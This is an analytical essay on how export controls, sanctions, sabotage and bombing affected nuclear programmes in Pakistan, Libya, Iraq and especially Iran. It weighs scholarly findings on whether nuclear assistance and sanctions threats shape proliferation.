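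Khan's buyers bought ordinary industrial goods, part by part, from Urenco's own suppliers. They rarely ordered anything made specially for nuclear use, because it would have been on the trigger list. The British government knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, electrical devices that also run lifts and factory machines. In October 1978, a British trade official accepted that controlling inverters was the only practicable way to stop one such sale, though he worried about the effect on ordinary trade. According to Stewart, Pakistan had working centrifuges by that year.

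Britain then had to ask other manufacturing countries one by one to follow its example. It avoided the Nuclear Suppliers Group, partly because it did not want to give the Soviet Union an opening in Pakistan and partly because France preferred informal contacts. The Americans were also lobbying governments, but mostly about reprocessing. Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have made the group a key forum for controlling dual-use goods. That is plausible, but the members would still have had to agree before 1978, and Khan already had the designs.

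Cancelling the French plant may have delayed Pakistan's plutonium bomb by many years, because the country did not start its first reactor for making weapons plutonium until 1998. But France had planned to sell the plant under safeguards, so inspectors would have had regular access to it, whereas they had none to Khan's enrichment plant. Cancelling the sale was probably still sensible, since Pakistan could have expelled the inspectors later and kept the plant.

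American pressure failed largely because the United States soon depended on Pakistan more than the reverse. Carter cut off aid in April 1979 over the enrichment programme. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for arms to the Afghan resistance. The Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. China also helped by giving Pakistan a bomb design. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb. Pakistan and India both tested weapons in May 1998 and fought a limited war the following year.

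The controls also had an unintended consequence. To get round them, Khan had built a network of middlemen, workshops and shipping routes, and from the late 1980s he used it to sell as well as buy. His customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya. An early report for the US Atomic Energy Commission, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, had warned that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, and could do it faster with help from a more experienced country.

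### Libya and Iraq

Libya bought a great deal from Khan but could use very little of it. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had sought nuclear help since about 1970, but the Soviet Union gave him only a research reactor subject to inspection. In the late 1990s he ordered a complete centrifuge plant from the network, which also sent him drawings of a bomb. By 2003 his engineers had set up only a few small groups of centrifuges, and many parts were still in crates. Kemp, whose history of centrifuge programmes appeared earlier, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya was one of very few countries whose own institutions had held it back. He added that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. The controls probably helped in this way, by forcing Libya to rely on smugglers instead of experienced foreign engineers.

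Qaddafi approached the British in March 2003 and renounced his weapons programmes that December, about two months after officials seized his centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*. He wanted the United States to lift its sanctions so that American oil companies could return. The invasion of Iraq may also have frightened him, and scholars still argue over which mattered more. Most of the sanctions punished Libya for terrorism, not for its nuclear programme, but lifting them was something valuable the Americans could offer.

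In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's government has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its bombs. Miller warns that sanctions will become harder to use if the United States keeps punishing adversaries even when they limit their nuclear programmes. He gives Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya as examples.

Iraq after 1991 was the most thorough case of technology denial. The UN Security Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and when the war ended it kept the ban in place to make Iraq disarm. From 1996 Iraq could sell oil to buy food and medicine, but the UN controlled the money. Inspectors worked to dismantle the nuclear programme until 1998, when they withdrew ahead of American and British bombing. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of mainly American investigators,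 concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had steadily lost the ability to restart it.

These measures kept Iraq from the bomb, but they did not prevent a war. After the inspectors left, other governments could not tell how well the measures were working. Saddam Hussein also encouraged some doubt about his weapons, because he did not want Iran to know that he was weak. American officials had said that sanctions would continue while he was in power, which gave him little reason to cooperate. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, largely over weapons that no longer existed. By then, the embargo had caused ordinary Iraqis severe suffering. Few other countries could be controlled this way, because the measures depended on a military defeat, inspectors inside the country and UN control of its oil income.

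### Does nuclear help spread the bomb?

Some researchers have compared many states rather than studying individual cases. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig compared states that did and did not receive what he called sensitive assistance between 1951 and 2000. This includes help with designing a bomb or building a plant to make material for one. He found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. He found that peaceful assistance also made states more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat.

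If they are right, refusing help should slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements, as Mao did with the Soviet Union. Some of the link Fuhrmann found may therefore exist because ambition leads to assistance, rather than the reverse. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot remove it when leaders hide their intentions.

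Other researchers doubt that assistance does much good even for a government that wants a bomb. Alexander Montgomery argues in *Stop Helping Me* that it can impede a programme. Engineers who receive machines and drawings may not learn the practical skills they would have picked up by building things themselves. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, describes how foreign cooperation harmed Yugoslavia's nuclear effort, partly by making it easier for scientists to leave. Libya's unopened crates fit this argument well, but China's experience does not, because Soviet help saved it a great deal of work.

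These findings conflict partly because countries differ so much in how well they absorb foreign technology. An average across all recipients combines China, where help was very useful, with Libya, where it was not. There are also few cases, so a statistical result can depend on how a researcher classifies a handful of them. Gheorghe writes in *Market of Doom* that more than thirty states have sought the bomb and only ten have built it.

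Civilian assistance can also discourage a weapons programme by giving a state something to lose. Rebecca Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* that once the risks were clear, suppliers used their exports to strengthen the rules against proliferation, for example by requiring recipients to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* adds that a country with nuclear power stations has more to fear from sanctions, because it may need foreign fuel and parts. Taiwan was in this position in 1976, and a supplier that had never sold it anything would have had less influence.

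Kemp's history of centrifuges in twenty countries is the main challenge to supply controls. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of those countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. He emphasises that Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. They still force states to spend time solving problems themselves and limit how good the centrifuges are.

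Kemp's evidence contradicts Kroenig's less than it might seem to. Kroenig asked whether assistance makes a bomb more likely, while Kemp asked whether a state can build centrifuges without it. A country that could build them alone might still finish years earlier with help. Kemp's sample also includes industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, which never built nuclear weapons. Their cases show that technical ability was not the deciding factor, and Kemp explains their restraint partly by their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States.

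### States that never started

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, discussed earlier, tested whether threats of sanctions can work without being carried out. It used a global sample of states from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions cases, and histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The United States did not threaten sanctions credibly until the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties into law. If the threats worked, states that depended on the United States for trade or protection should then have become less likely to seek the bomb. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, found that they did, and that this accounts for much of the worldwide decline in new programmes. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the following decades, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

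Suppose, for example, that ten states want a bomb, and seven of them depend on American trade or protection. The threat of sanctions deters those seven. The other three go ahead, and American sanctions fail to stop them. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find three failures and no successes, although the policy stopped seven of the ten programmes.

South Korea and Taiwan seem to be exceptions, since both had already begun work when the United States stopped them. Miller argues that they started before the threats were credible and had underestimated the risk. Once they understood it, they gave up because they had too much to lose. Later programmes were mostly in states with few American ties, such as Libya, whose leaders expected sanctions and went ahead anyway.

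Other changes in the same years could also explain the decline. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's later book, includes two of them. Julia Macdonald points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began in the same decade as the sanctions laws. Andrew Coe points to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, which each held back its own allies. The suppliers' group cannot explain all of the decline, because it did not meet between 1977 and 1991, though its first guidelines stayed in force. General export rules also do not easily explain Miller's finding that the decline was concentrated among states dependent on the United States. Coe's view fits this finding better, since Washington needed some way to restrain its own allies.

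Selection effects therefore explain much of the gap between Miller's results and the poor record of sanctions against active programmes. They could also explain some of Fuhrmann's findings, but they do not settle the argument between Kroenig and Montgomery, who disagree about what a state can do with the help it receives.

Eliza Gheorghe offers a different explanation, focused on sellers, in *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market* (2019). She argues that when many suppliers compete, buyers can play them off against each other, as Argentina and India could in the early decades of nuclear trade. The great powers can restrain this competition, most effectively when one of them is dominant and least effectively when there are several rivals. The Khan network fits her theory poorly, because it sold to Libya in the 1990s, when American power was at its height. Her argument applies better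 to governments than to smugglers, because the United States had to find smugglers before it could put pressure on them.

Miller and Gheorghe both argue that the success of supply controls depends heavily on American power. Bell (2023) argues the same, and counts as part of that power both military and economic strength and the American position in civilian nuclear energy. That position has weakened since the 1970s. Russia now builds far more reactors abroad than the United States, and China can offer loans and weapons. A government that can get these things from Moscow or Beijing has less reason to give up a weapons programme when Washington objects.

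## What did supply denial and sanctions do to Iran's nuclear programme?

Before the 1979 revolution, Western companies competed to sell Iran nuclear technology. The shah wanted 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power by the end of the century. His government put a billion dollars into Eurodif, a French-led enrichment consortium, for a 10 percent share and access to its fuel. Most of these projects collapsed within months of the revolution, and Iran's new rulers were as responsible as the suppliers.

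### The suppliers leave

According to the *Iran Nuclear Overview* by NTI, a Washington research group, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, opposed nuclear technology, and many of Iran's nuclear experts fled. The United States stopped sending fuel for Tehran's research reactor. In July 1979 the German company Kraftwerk Union ended work on the Bushehr power station because Iran had missed its payments, according to The Iran Primer's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. Iran also stopped paying Eurodif and never received any of its uranium, which Iranian negotiators still held against the French thirty years later.

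By 1984 Khomeini had changed his mind and wanted Bushehr finished. But Iran was at war with Iraq, which bombed the site several times, and the Germans abandoned it. Iran turned to other suppliers, and American diplomats tried to dissuade each one.

In 1987 Argentina agreed to supply a new core for the Tehran reactor that would let it run on uranium enriched to about 20 percent instead of 90. JTA's *Argentina to pay fine to Iran for canceling nuclear contract* reports that Washington let that work go ahead. But in February 1992, under American and Israeli pressure, Argentina stopped the shipment of a small reactor, and Iran later sought $90 million in damages. The United States also blocked Argentine help with enrichment and with making heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and is useful for producing plutonium.

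China offered Iran a research reactor suited to making plutonium, two power reactors and a plant to turn uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, but under American pressure it delivered none of them. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* reports that in 1997 China promised the United States that it would start no new nuclear projects in Iran, and kept only two small existing ones. Russia agreed in 1995 to finish Bushehr and secretly offered a centrifuge plant. After President Clinton complained to Boris Yeltsin, Yeltsin kept the Bushehr contract but dropped the more sensitive work. American officials believe that individual Russian scientists and institutes continued to help Iran, including with a heavy-water reactor at Arak.

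This diplomacy stopped Iran from buying a complete enrichment plant, which would have saved it years, but it was less effective at keeping technical knowledge from reaching Iran. Iran used Chinese plans to build the uranium gas plant at Isfahan itself, much as China had finished its own plants after the Soviet engineers left.

Meanwhile, Iran was buying centrifuge technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. It secretly imported an early model, the P-1, in 1987. Between 1994 and 1996 it received parts for 500 more and drawings of a better machine, the P-2. The refusals of the 1990s cannot have driven Iran to the black market, because Iran was already buying there five years before Argentina stopped the reactor. They may have made the second round of purchases more attractive, and they left Iran more dependent on a supplier that sent no inspectors and told no government what it had sold.

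### Steel and carbon fibre

After exiles revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, Iran suspended much of its centrifuge work while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. It resumed enrichment in February 2006. That July the UN Security Council demanded that it stop, and when Iran refused, the council passed a series of sanctions resolutions, the last in June 2010. These banned sales of nuclear and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of people and companies involved. Many exporters already had such controls, but the resolutions obliged every UN member to have them.

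The most useful of these controls were on materials. A centrifuge separates uranium better when its rotor spins faster, but the speed puts the rotor under enormous stress, so it has to be strong and flexible. The rotor of the IR-1, Iran's version of the P-1, is made of short aluminium tubes joined by thin, flexible sections called bellows. The bellows are made of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy that few companies produce to the necessary quality. The P-2's rotor is made entirely of this steel and can spin faster. Henderson (2011), in *Diplomacy, Sanctions, and Sabotage*, notes that Iran had the P-2 designs but did not seem to be building the machine, perhaps because it was too difficult. Iranian engineers worked instead on a carbon-fibre rotor, but carbon fibre was also hard to buy.

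Engineers also tried making the bellows of one advanced centrifuge model from carbon fibre because they could not get enough steel. In *Preventing Iran from Getting Nuclear Weapons*, Albright, Brannan and colleagues (2012) thought such substitutions slowed the work and made the machines more likely to fail. Meanwhile, Iran had to rely on the IR-1, about one in ten of which broke each year.

In 2003 Iran had installed between 100 and 200 centrifuges. By 2009 it had about 9,000 at Natanz, where it planned 50,000, and the number then stayed roughly level for almost three years. Albright and Stricker estimated in *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* in January 2011 that Iran had enough material for at most 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges, including 2,000 that had already broken, and for about 1,000 advanced machines. A year later Iran bolted more than 8,000 empty IR-1 casings to the floor, and Albright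 and his colleagues wondered whether Iran was bluffing.

By late 2013 international inspectors counted about 19,000 installed centrifuges in Iran, some 18,000 of them IR-1s. That was more IR-1s than outsiders had estimated, so Iran had evidently smuggled in more steel than they realised or learned to make its own. The estimate for advanced centrifuges was much more accurate, since Iran had installed only about 1,000 and was not yet enriching uranium in any of them.

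The model of centrifuge matters more than the total number. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) gives output figures that imply an IR-2m, one of the advanced models, does about five times the work of an IR-1. Only about half of Iran's 19,000 centrifuges were enriching in 2013, and fewer than 2,000 IR-2ms could have done the same work in a much smaller building. Supply controls failed to limit the number of centrifuges, but they probably helped to keep Iran dependent on the inferior IR-1.

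It is harder to say how much of the delay supply denial and sanctions caused, because the suspension that ended in 2006 also slowed Iran, its own engineers made mistakes, and the Stuxnet computer worm broke about a thousand centrifuges. Albright and colleagues argue that the suspension and Iran's own failings cannot explain the whole delay, which seems right. They also claim that Iran would probably have had nuclear weapons by 2012 without outside pressure. That goes further than their evidence, because they found no sign that Iran's leaders had decided to build any. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had halted its organised work on weapon design in 2003.

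### The reactor that needed fuel

By 2009 the Tehran research reactor, which made medical isotopes, was running out of the fuel enriched to 20 percent that Argentina had supplied. Iran could not yet make this fuel itself, so in June it asked the IAEA to find a seller. Few countries made the fuel, and a 2006 Security Council resolution restricted its sale to Iran.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, suggested supplying the fuel anyway, so that Iran would have no reason to enrich uranium to 20 percent itself. Enriching to 20 percent is most of the work of reaching 90 percent. Finished fuel is much safer than enriched gas, because anyone who wanted to use it for a bomb would first have to take it apart and turn the uranium back into gas.

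American and Russian officials turned his idea into an exchange. Iran would send Russia 1,200 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent, roughly three quarters of its stock and about enough for one bomb if enriched further. In return it would get about 120 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, which France would make into enough fuel to run the reactor for 10 to 15 years. The exchange would also leave Iran with too little uranium for a weapon while the two sides negotiated about everything else.

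Iran agreed in principle in Geneva on 1 October 2009, and negotiators in Vienna settled a text three weeks later. The United States, France and Russia approved it, but Iran stalled. It then asked to hand over its uranium in 400-kilogram batches, giving up each batch only when it received fuel. The fuel would take about a year to make, so Iran would have kept its whole stock in the meantime and added to it. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to about 20 percent.

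Some American officials thought Iran had planned this all along. Gary Samore, then President Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction, called Iran's request "basically a ruse" to justify higher enrichment. His remark appears in the Belfer Center's *The Deal That Got Away*, co-written by Daniel Poneman, who led the American delegation in Vienna. Iran's later conduct gives this view some support. By February 2012 it had used very little of its 20 percent uranium for fuel, yet it had just tripled production. Some stockpiling was reasonable because Iran was still learning to make fuel plates, but it had no obvious medical reason to hurry.

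The other reading is that Iran made the material because nobody would simply sell it the fuel. Iranian politics in late 2009 fit this reading better than they fit a plan to deceive. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, usually a hardliner, publicly defended the exchange. His rivals, who accused him of stealing that June's election, attacked it, though several of them had earlier favoured compromise. Samore himself blamed the collapse "entirely" on Iranian domestic politics. The request could have begun as a ruse and still led to a real bargain, but it would be odd for Ahmadinejad to risk political support by defending an offer he meant to reject.

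Brazil and Turkey revived the idea in May 2010, when they persuaded Iran to agree to send 1,200 kilograms to Turkey. By then that was only about half of Iran's stock, and the agreement did not mention its new enrichment to 20 percent. The United States had also just won Russian and Chinese support for more sanctions, and it turned the offer down. Critics saw this as evidence that Washington had never been serious.

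Iran really was short of reactor fuel, and Western governments offered to supply it if Iran gave up most of its uranium. An unconditional sale would have tested Iran's intentions at little risk, because the fuel was hard to misuse, but it would have left Iran's larger uranium stockpile in place, which was Washington's main worry. In hindsight, the West asked for too much in return for a little fuel, and when the deal failed, Iran used the shortage as a civilian excuse for its most dangerous step so far.

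### Oil, banks and the right to enrich

To work, economic sanctions had to change the Iranian government's mind, unlike the controls on steel and carbon fibre. Until 2011 they had little success, partly because oil prices were rising and Iran earned more from exports in 2010 than in 2009.

In November 2011 the IAEA published a detailed report on Iran's past weapons research. Russia and China opposed further UN measures, so the United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions. Congress threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, but exempted countries that cut their purchases significantly. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. Iran's exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million by mid-2013, and its economy shrank by about 10 percent in two years, according to Brendan Thomas-Noone of the University of Sydney. In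 June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from the sanctions. Thomas-Noone concludes that sanctions did much to force Iran to negotiate.

Others give more credit to a change in American policy. In early 2011 the United States and its partners still insisted that Iran should not enrich uranium at all. In March 2013, three months before Rouhani's election, American officials said at secret talks in Oman that they might accept a small enrichment programme under strict limits. Iran had offered the Europeans a limited programme in 2005, before any UN sanctions, but they wanted enrichment to stop.

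The earlier failures suggest that a deal required both heavy sanctions and American acceptance of some enrichment. Talks failed in 2012, when Iran was under heavy economic pressure but still faced a demand to stop all enrichment. The fuel exchange proposed in 2009 would have let Iran keep enriching, and Iran nearly agreed under much lighter sanctions, then backed out. Both conditions were present only in 2013, and the two sides signed an interim agreement that November. Sanctions probably made Iran's leaders willing to make politically difficult concessions, and American acceptance of some enrichment gave them a deal they could sign. Samore, who thought pressure was essential, also said that economic sanctions could never have persuaded Iran to give up enrichment completely and permanently.

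Iran kept installing centrifuges while the sanctions were building up, so in 2013 the West had to negotiate over 19,000 machines instead of the few hundred it could have negotiated over in 2005.

### What the 2015 agreement did

Iran reached the full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union in July 2015. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas and could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, all at Natanz. It had to stop enriching at Fordow, its underground plant near Qom, and rebuild the Arak reactor so that it would produce little plutonium. Inspectors could visit more places and monitor centrifuge production. In January 2016 the other parties lifted the nuclear sanctions.

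American officials estimated that Iran would have needed two or three months to make enough uranium for one bomb before these limits, and about a year under them. A rough calculation with Lincy and Milhollin's figures is consistent with the one-year estimate. Making one bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 4,000 units of enrichment work, and an IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.8 units a year, so the 5,060 permitted machines could do about 4,050 units in a year. The small stock of enriched uranium would have given Iran a head start, but reconnecting the machines to make weapons-grade material would have taken time. These estimates exclude the time needed to build the bomb itself.

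The agreement provided a year's warning and regular inspections, but it did not stop Iran from learning about centrifuges. Several limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years, and critics argued that Iran could wait them out. But Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that before the negotiations the United States had been closer to war with Iran than at any time since 1979. Compared with that, the warning time and inspections made both sides considerably safer.

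### After the American withdrawal

President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. He wanted a broader agreement that would end enrichment and cover missiles and Iran's allies in the region. Iran's oil exports fell sharply again, but this time no agreement followed, which suggests that the terms on offer in 2013 had mattered as much as the economic pressure.

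Iran kept to the limits for about a year, while the Europeans tried and failed to make up for the lost trade. Iran then broke the limits in steps. In the summer of 2019 it passed the caps on enrichment level and stockpile, and that November it restarted enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it dropped all limits on centrifuges, and a year later it resumed enriching to 20 percent. It stopped allowing the extra inspections in February 2021, began enriching to 60 percent that April, and had the IAEA's monitoring equipment removed from centrifuge factories and other sites in June 2022. The slow pace looks like bargaining, since each step put pressure on the other governments and Iran could have reversed most of them.

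By May 2025 Iran was enriching with more than 9,000 advanced centrifuges at its two main plants, according to Lincy and Milhollin's figures. In 2011 Albright and Stricker had thought it might have parts for 1,000. Iran had solved its material problems while under some of the harshest economic sanctions any country has faced. The earlier controls therefore delayed the advanced machines by several years, perhaps by a decade counting the time under the agreement, but did not prevent Iran from acquiring them.

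Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran could by then enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week. This is a theoretical minimum that assumes every machine runs well, and Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal and build the weapons. Even so, seven years of renewed sanctions had not preserved the year of warning that the agreement provided in 2016.

### The UN sanctions return

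The 2015 agreement had an unusual provision, which diplomats called snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions. Any party could complain that Iran was seriously violating the deal. The Security Council then had 30 days to vote to continue sanctions relief, and if it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. Russia and China could not veto their return, because a veto would only block the continued relief. The provision was due to lapse in October 2025.

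Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China say the snapback was illegal, partly because the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement first (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*).

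UN sanctions again require every member to refuse Iran arms and missile technology and to freeze the listed assets, but Russia and China, two of the countries best able to supply Iran, reject the whole arrangement. A year after the sanctions returned, the committee that oversees them had no chairman and no experts to investigate violations, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the experts' mandate. Both countries had voted for the 2010 sanctions, but even then Albright and colleagues considered China the largest gap in the controls, since smugglers could buy Western goods there through front companies. Without Chinese and Russian cooperation, the remaining governments can still seize some shipments and punish some banks, but they cannot close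 Iran's main routes of supply.

The sanctions have not restored inspections either. Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as Bushehr, but has kept them away from the bombed ones since June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China among those opposed. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), further action there is unlikely. The agency cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent that Iran had before the bombing. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that month that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a wider agreement.

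## Did sabotage, killings and bombing buy time in Iran?

Export controls could keep parts from reaching Iran, but they could not stop the centrifuges it was already running, so the United States and Israel turned to sabotage. The CIA recruited smugglers to sell Iran faulty goods, much as it had done with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. In 2006, power supplies for Iran's centrifuges blew up because the Americans had tampered with them before delivery. David Sanger describes the operation in *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* (The New York Times, 2016) and adds that many of President Obama's aides thought sabotage had helped persuade Iran to accept the 2015 agreement.

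### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz. President George W. Bush authorised the operation and Obama expanded it. Zero Day's *Going Nuclear*, a timeline of attacks on Iran's programme, describes a first version in 2007 that trapped gas inside the centrifuges, and a second in 2009 and 2010 that made them speed up and slow down.

About 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz broke in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright and Stricker thought Stuxnet was probably a major cause, but they also suspected badly made parts and faults in the plant's control system. About a tenth of the machines failed every year anyway, so Stuxnet may have added roughly a year's worth of ordinary breakages.

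Estimates of the delay vary widely. Kaspersky Lab, a computer security company, suggested five years or more, while Sanger thought it was probably "only a year or so". Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of any effect circumstantial and inconclusive. She relied on inspectors' measurements of the uranium at Natanz, which showed the plant performing better every year, including during the attack. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist quoted by the Cato Institute, thought the attack caused "only a temporary slow-down" at best. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

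These findings can be reconciled, because a plant can produce more each year and still produce less than it would have without the attack. Barzashka accepts that growth might have been faster. A report from early 2011, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, gives what seems the most plausible account: Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. Iran had many idle centrifuges at Natanz, and during 2010 it raised the number enriching uranium from about 4,000 to 5,000. The loss of 1,000 machines might have mattered more if Iran had been as short of steel for new ones as outsiders believed.

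Barzashka goes further and argues that Stuxnet was "of net benefit" to Iran if it wanted a bomb. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she argues that Iran learned to protect its plants better and that the outside world relaxed because it believed the programme had suffered a serious setback. The first reason is plausible, but the second does not fit what happened next, since the United States and Europe imposed their harshest sanctions in 2012. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, later wrote that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had nearly ordered an attack on Iran three times and had come closest that year.

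Some American officials had hoped Stuxnet would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. If it helped hold Israel back until negotiations became serious in 2013, a short delay was valuable. The number of broken centrifuges can't establish whether Stuxnet had this effect.

### The killing of scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four people linked to Iran's nuclear programme. Most observers blamed Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. One victim was Majid Shahriari, a physicist who specialised in the behaviour of neutrons, which matters for both reactors and bombs. Another, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, bought equipment for Natanz. Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, denounced the killings without naming Israel.

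It is hard to find any delay that the killings caused. Iran roughly doubled its number of centrifuges between 2010 and 2013, so the killings did not stop enrichment. Shahriari's knowledge would have been more useful for designing a bomb, but Iran had apparently halted its organised work on that years earlier. The deaths may have frightened younger scientists away from the field, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting that.

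Iran's response is easier to see. On the day Shahriari died, attackers also tried to kill Fereydoon Abbasi, an expert in separating uranium isotopes, but he jumped from his car in time. Less than three months later, Iran put him in charge of its atomic energy organisation. In February 2012, a month after Roshan's death, bombers attacked Israeli diplomats in India and tried to in Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied it. Iranian officials also accused the IAEA of leaking scientists' names, and have made similar accusations against inspectors ever since.

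### The steps to 60 percent

The attacks became more frequent again after the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. That November, assassins using a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the leader of Iran's earlier weapons research.

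Four days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent and install more advanced centrifuges. The law also required an end to the extra inspections under the 2015 agreement unless other governments lifted their oil and banking sanctions within about two months. Iran began the higher enrichment and ended the extra inspections early in 2021.

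On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the power to the underground plant at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges. Iran called it Israeli sabotage. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and it began within the week. It used a small pilot plant above ground, so it did not have to wait for repairs to the main one. Iran probably lost months of ordinary production to the explosion, but within days it was making material much closer to weapons grade than any it had made before.

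The attacks may have hastened these steps rather than caused them. Iran had been breaking the agreement's limits since 2019, before either attack, and parliament was already working on the law before Fakhrizadeh died. Its hardliners had another reason to hurry, because Joe Biden had just won the American presidential election and was offering to return to the agreement. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy, and the killing made that position much harder to defend. Parliament might well have passed something similar anyway, but probably later or with looser deadlines.

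The case that sabotage caused Iran's decision is stronger for enrichment to 60 percent. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had mentioned that level as a possibility in February 2021, so the idea predated the explosion. But the law had not required it, and talks on reviving the agreement had opened in Vienna only five days before the explosion. Rouhani described the step as an answer to the sabotage. Without the attack, Iran would have had less reason to take such a provocative step just as the talks were starting, though it might have done so later if they had stalled.

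Sabotage also made the programme harder to monitor. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made centrifuge parts, destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras. Iran refused for months to let the agency replace it. Inspectors had already lost access to such workshops that February, and since then nobody outside Iran has been able to say how many centrifuges the country has made.

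### What happened in Iraq after 1981

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual precedent for bombing Iran. Eight aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor before it started running. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off Iraq's drive for a bomb. Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting, without consistent political support for a bomb, according to a summary in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*.

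The political scientist Dan Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. Some of this account comes from the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, who contradict one another. One of them, Khidhir Hamza, claimed that Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979, but several people who knew the programme considered him unreliable.

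Defenders of the raid reply that it still removed Iraq's nearest route to a bomb. Reiter sets out Jeremy Tamsett's argument that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up plutonium and turn to uranium enrichment, which was harder and had not been mastered by Iraq by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower and more difficult.

The main question is whether Iraq could have used the reactor to make a bomb at all. A sophisticated bomb needs about five kilograms of plutonium. Israel estimated that the reactor could make eight kilograms a year, the French four, the Iraqis two and the CIA one. Iraq could therefore have had enough within a year of starting by Israel's estimate, but would have needed five years by the CIA's. It would also have had to hide the work from French technicians who were always on the site. Reiter points out that producing enough for one bomb would have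 meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, and that France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it noticed.

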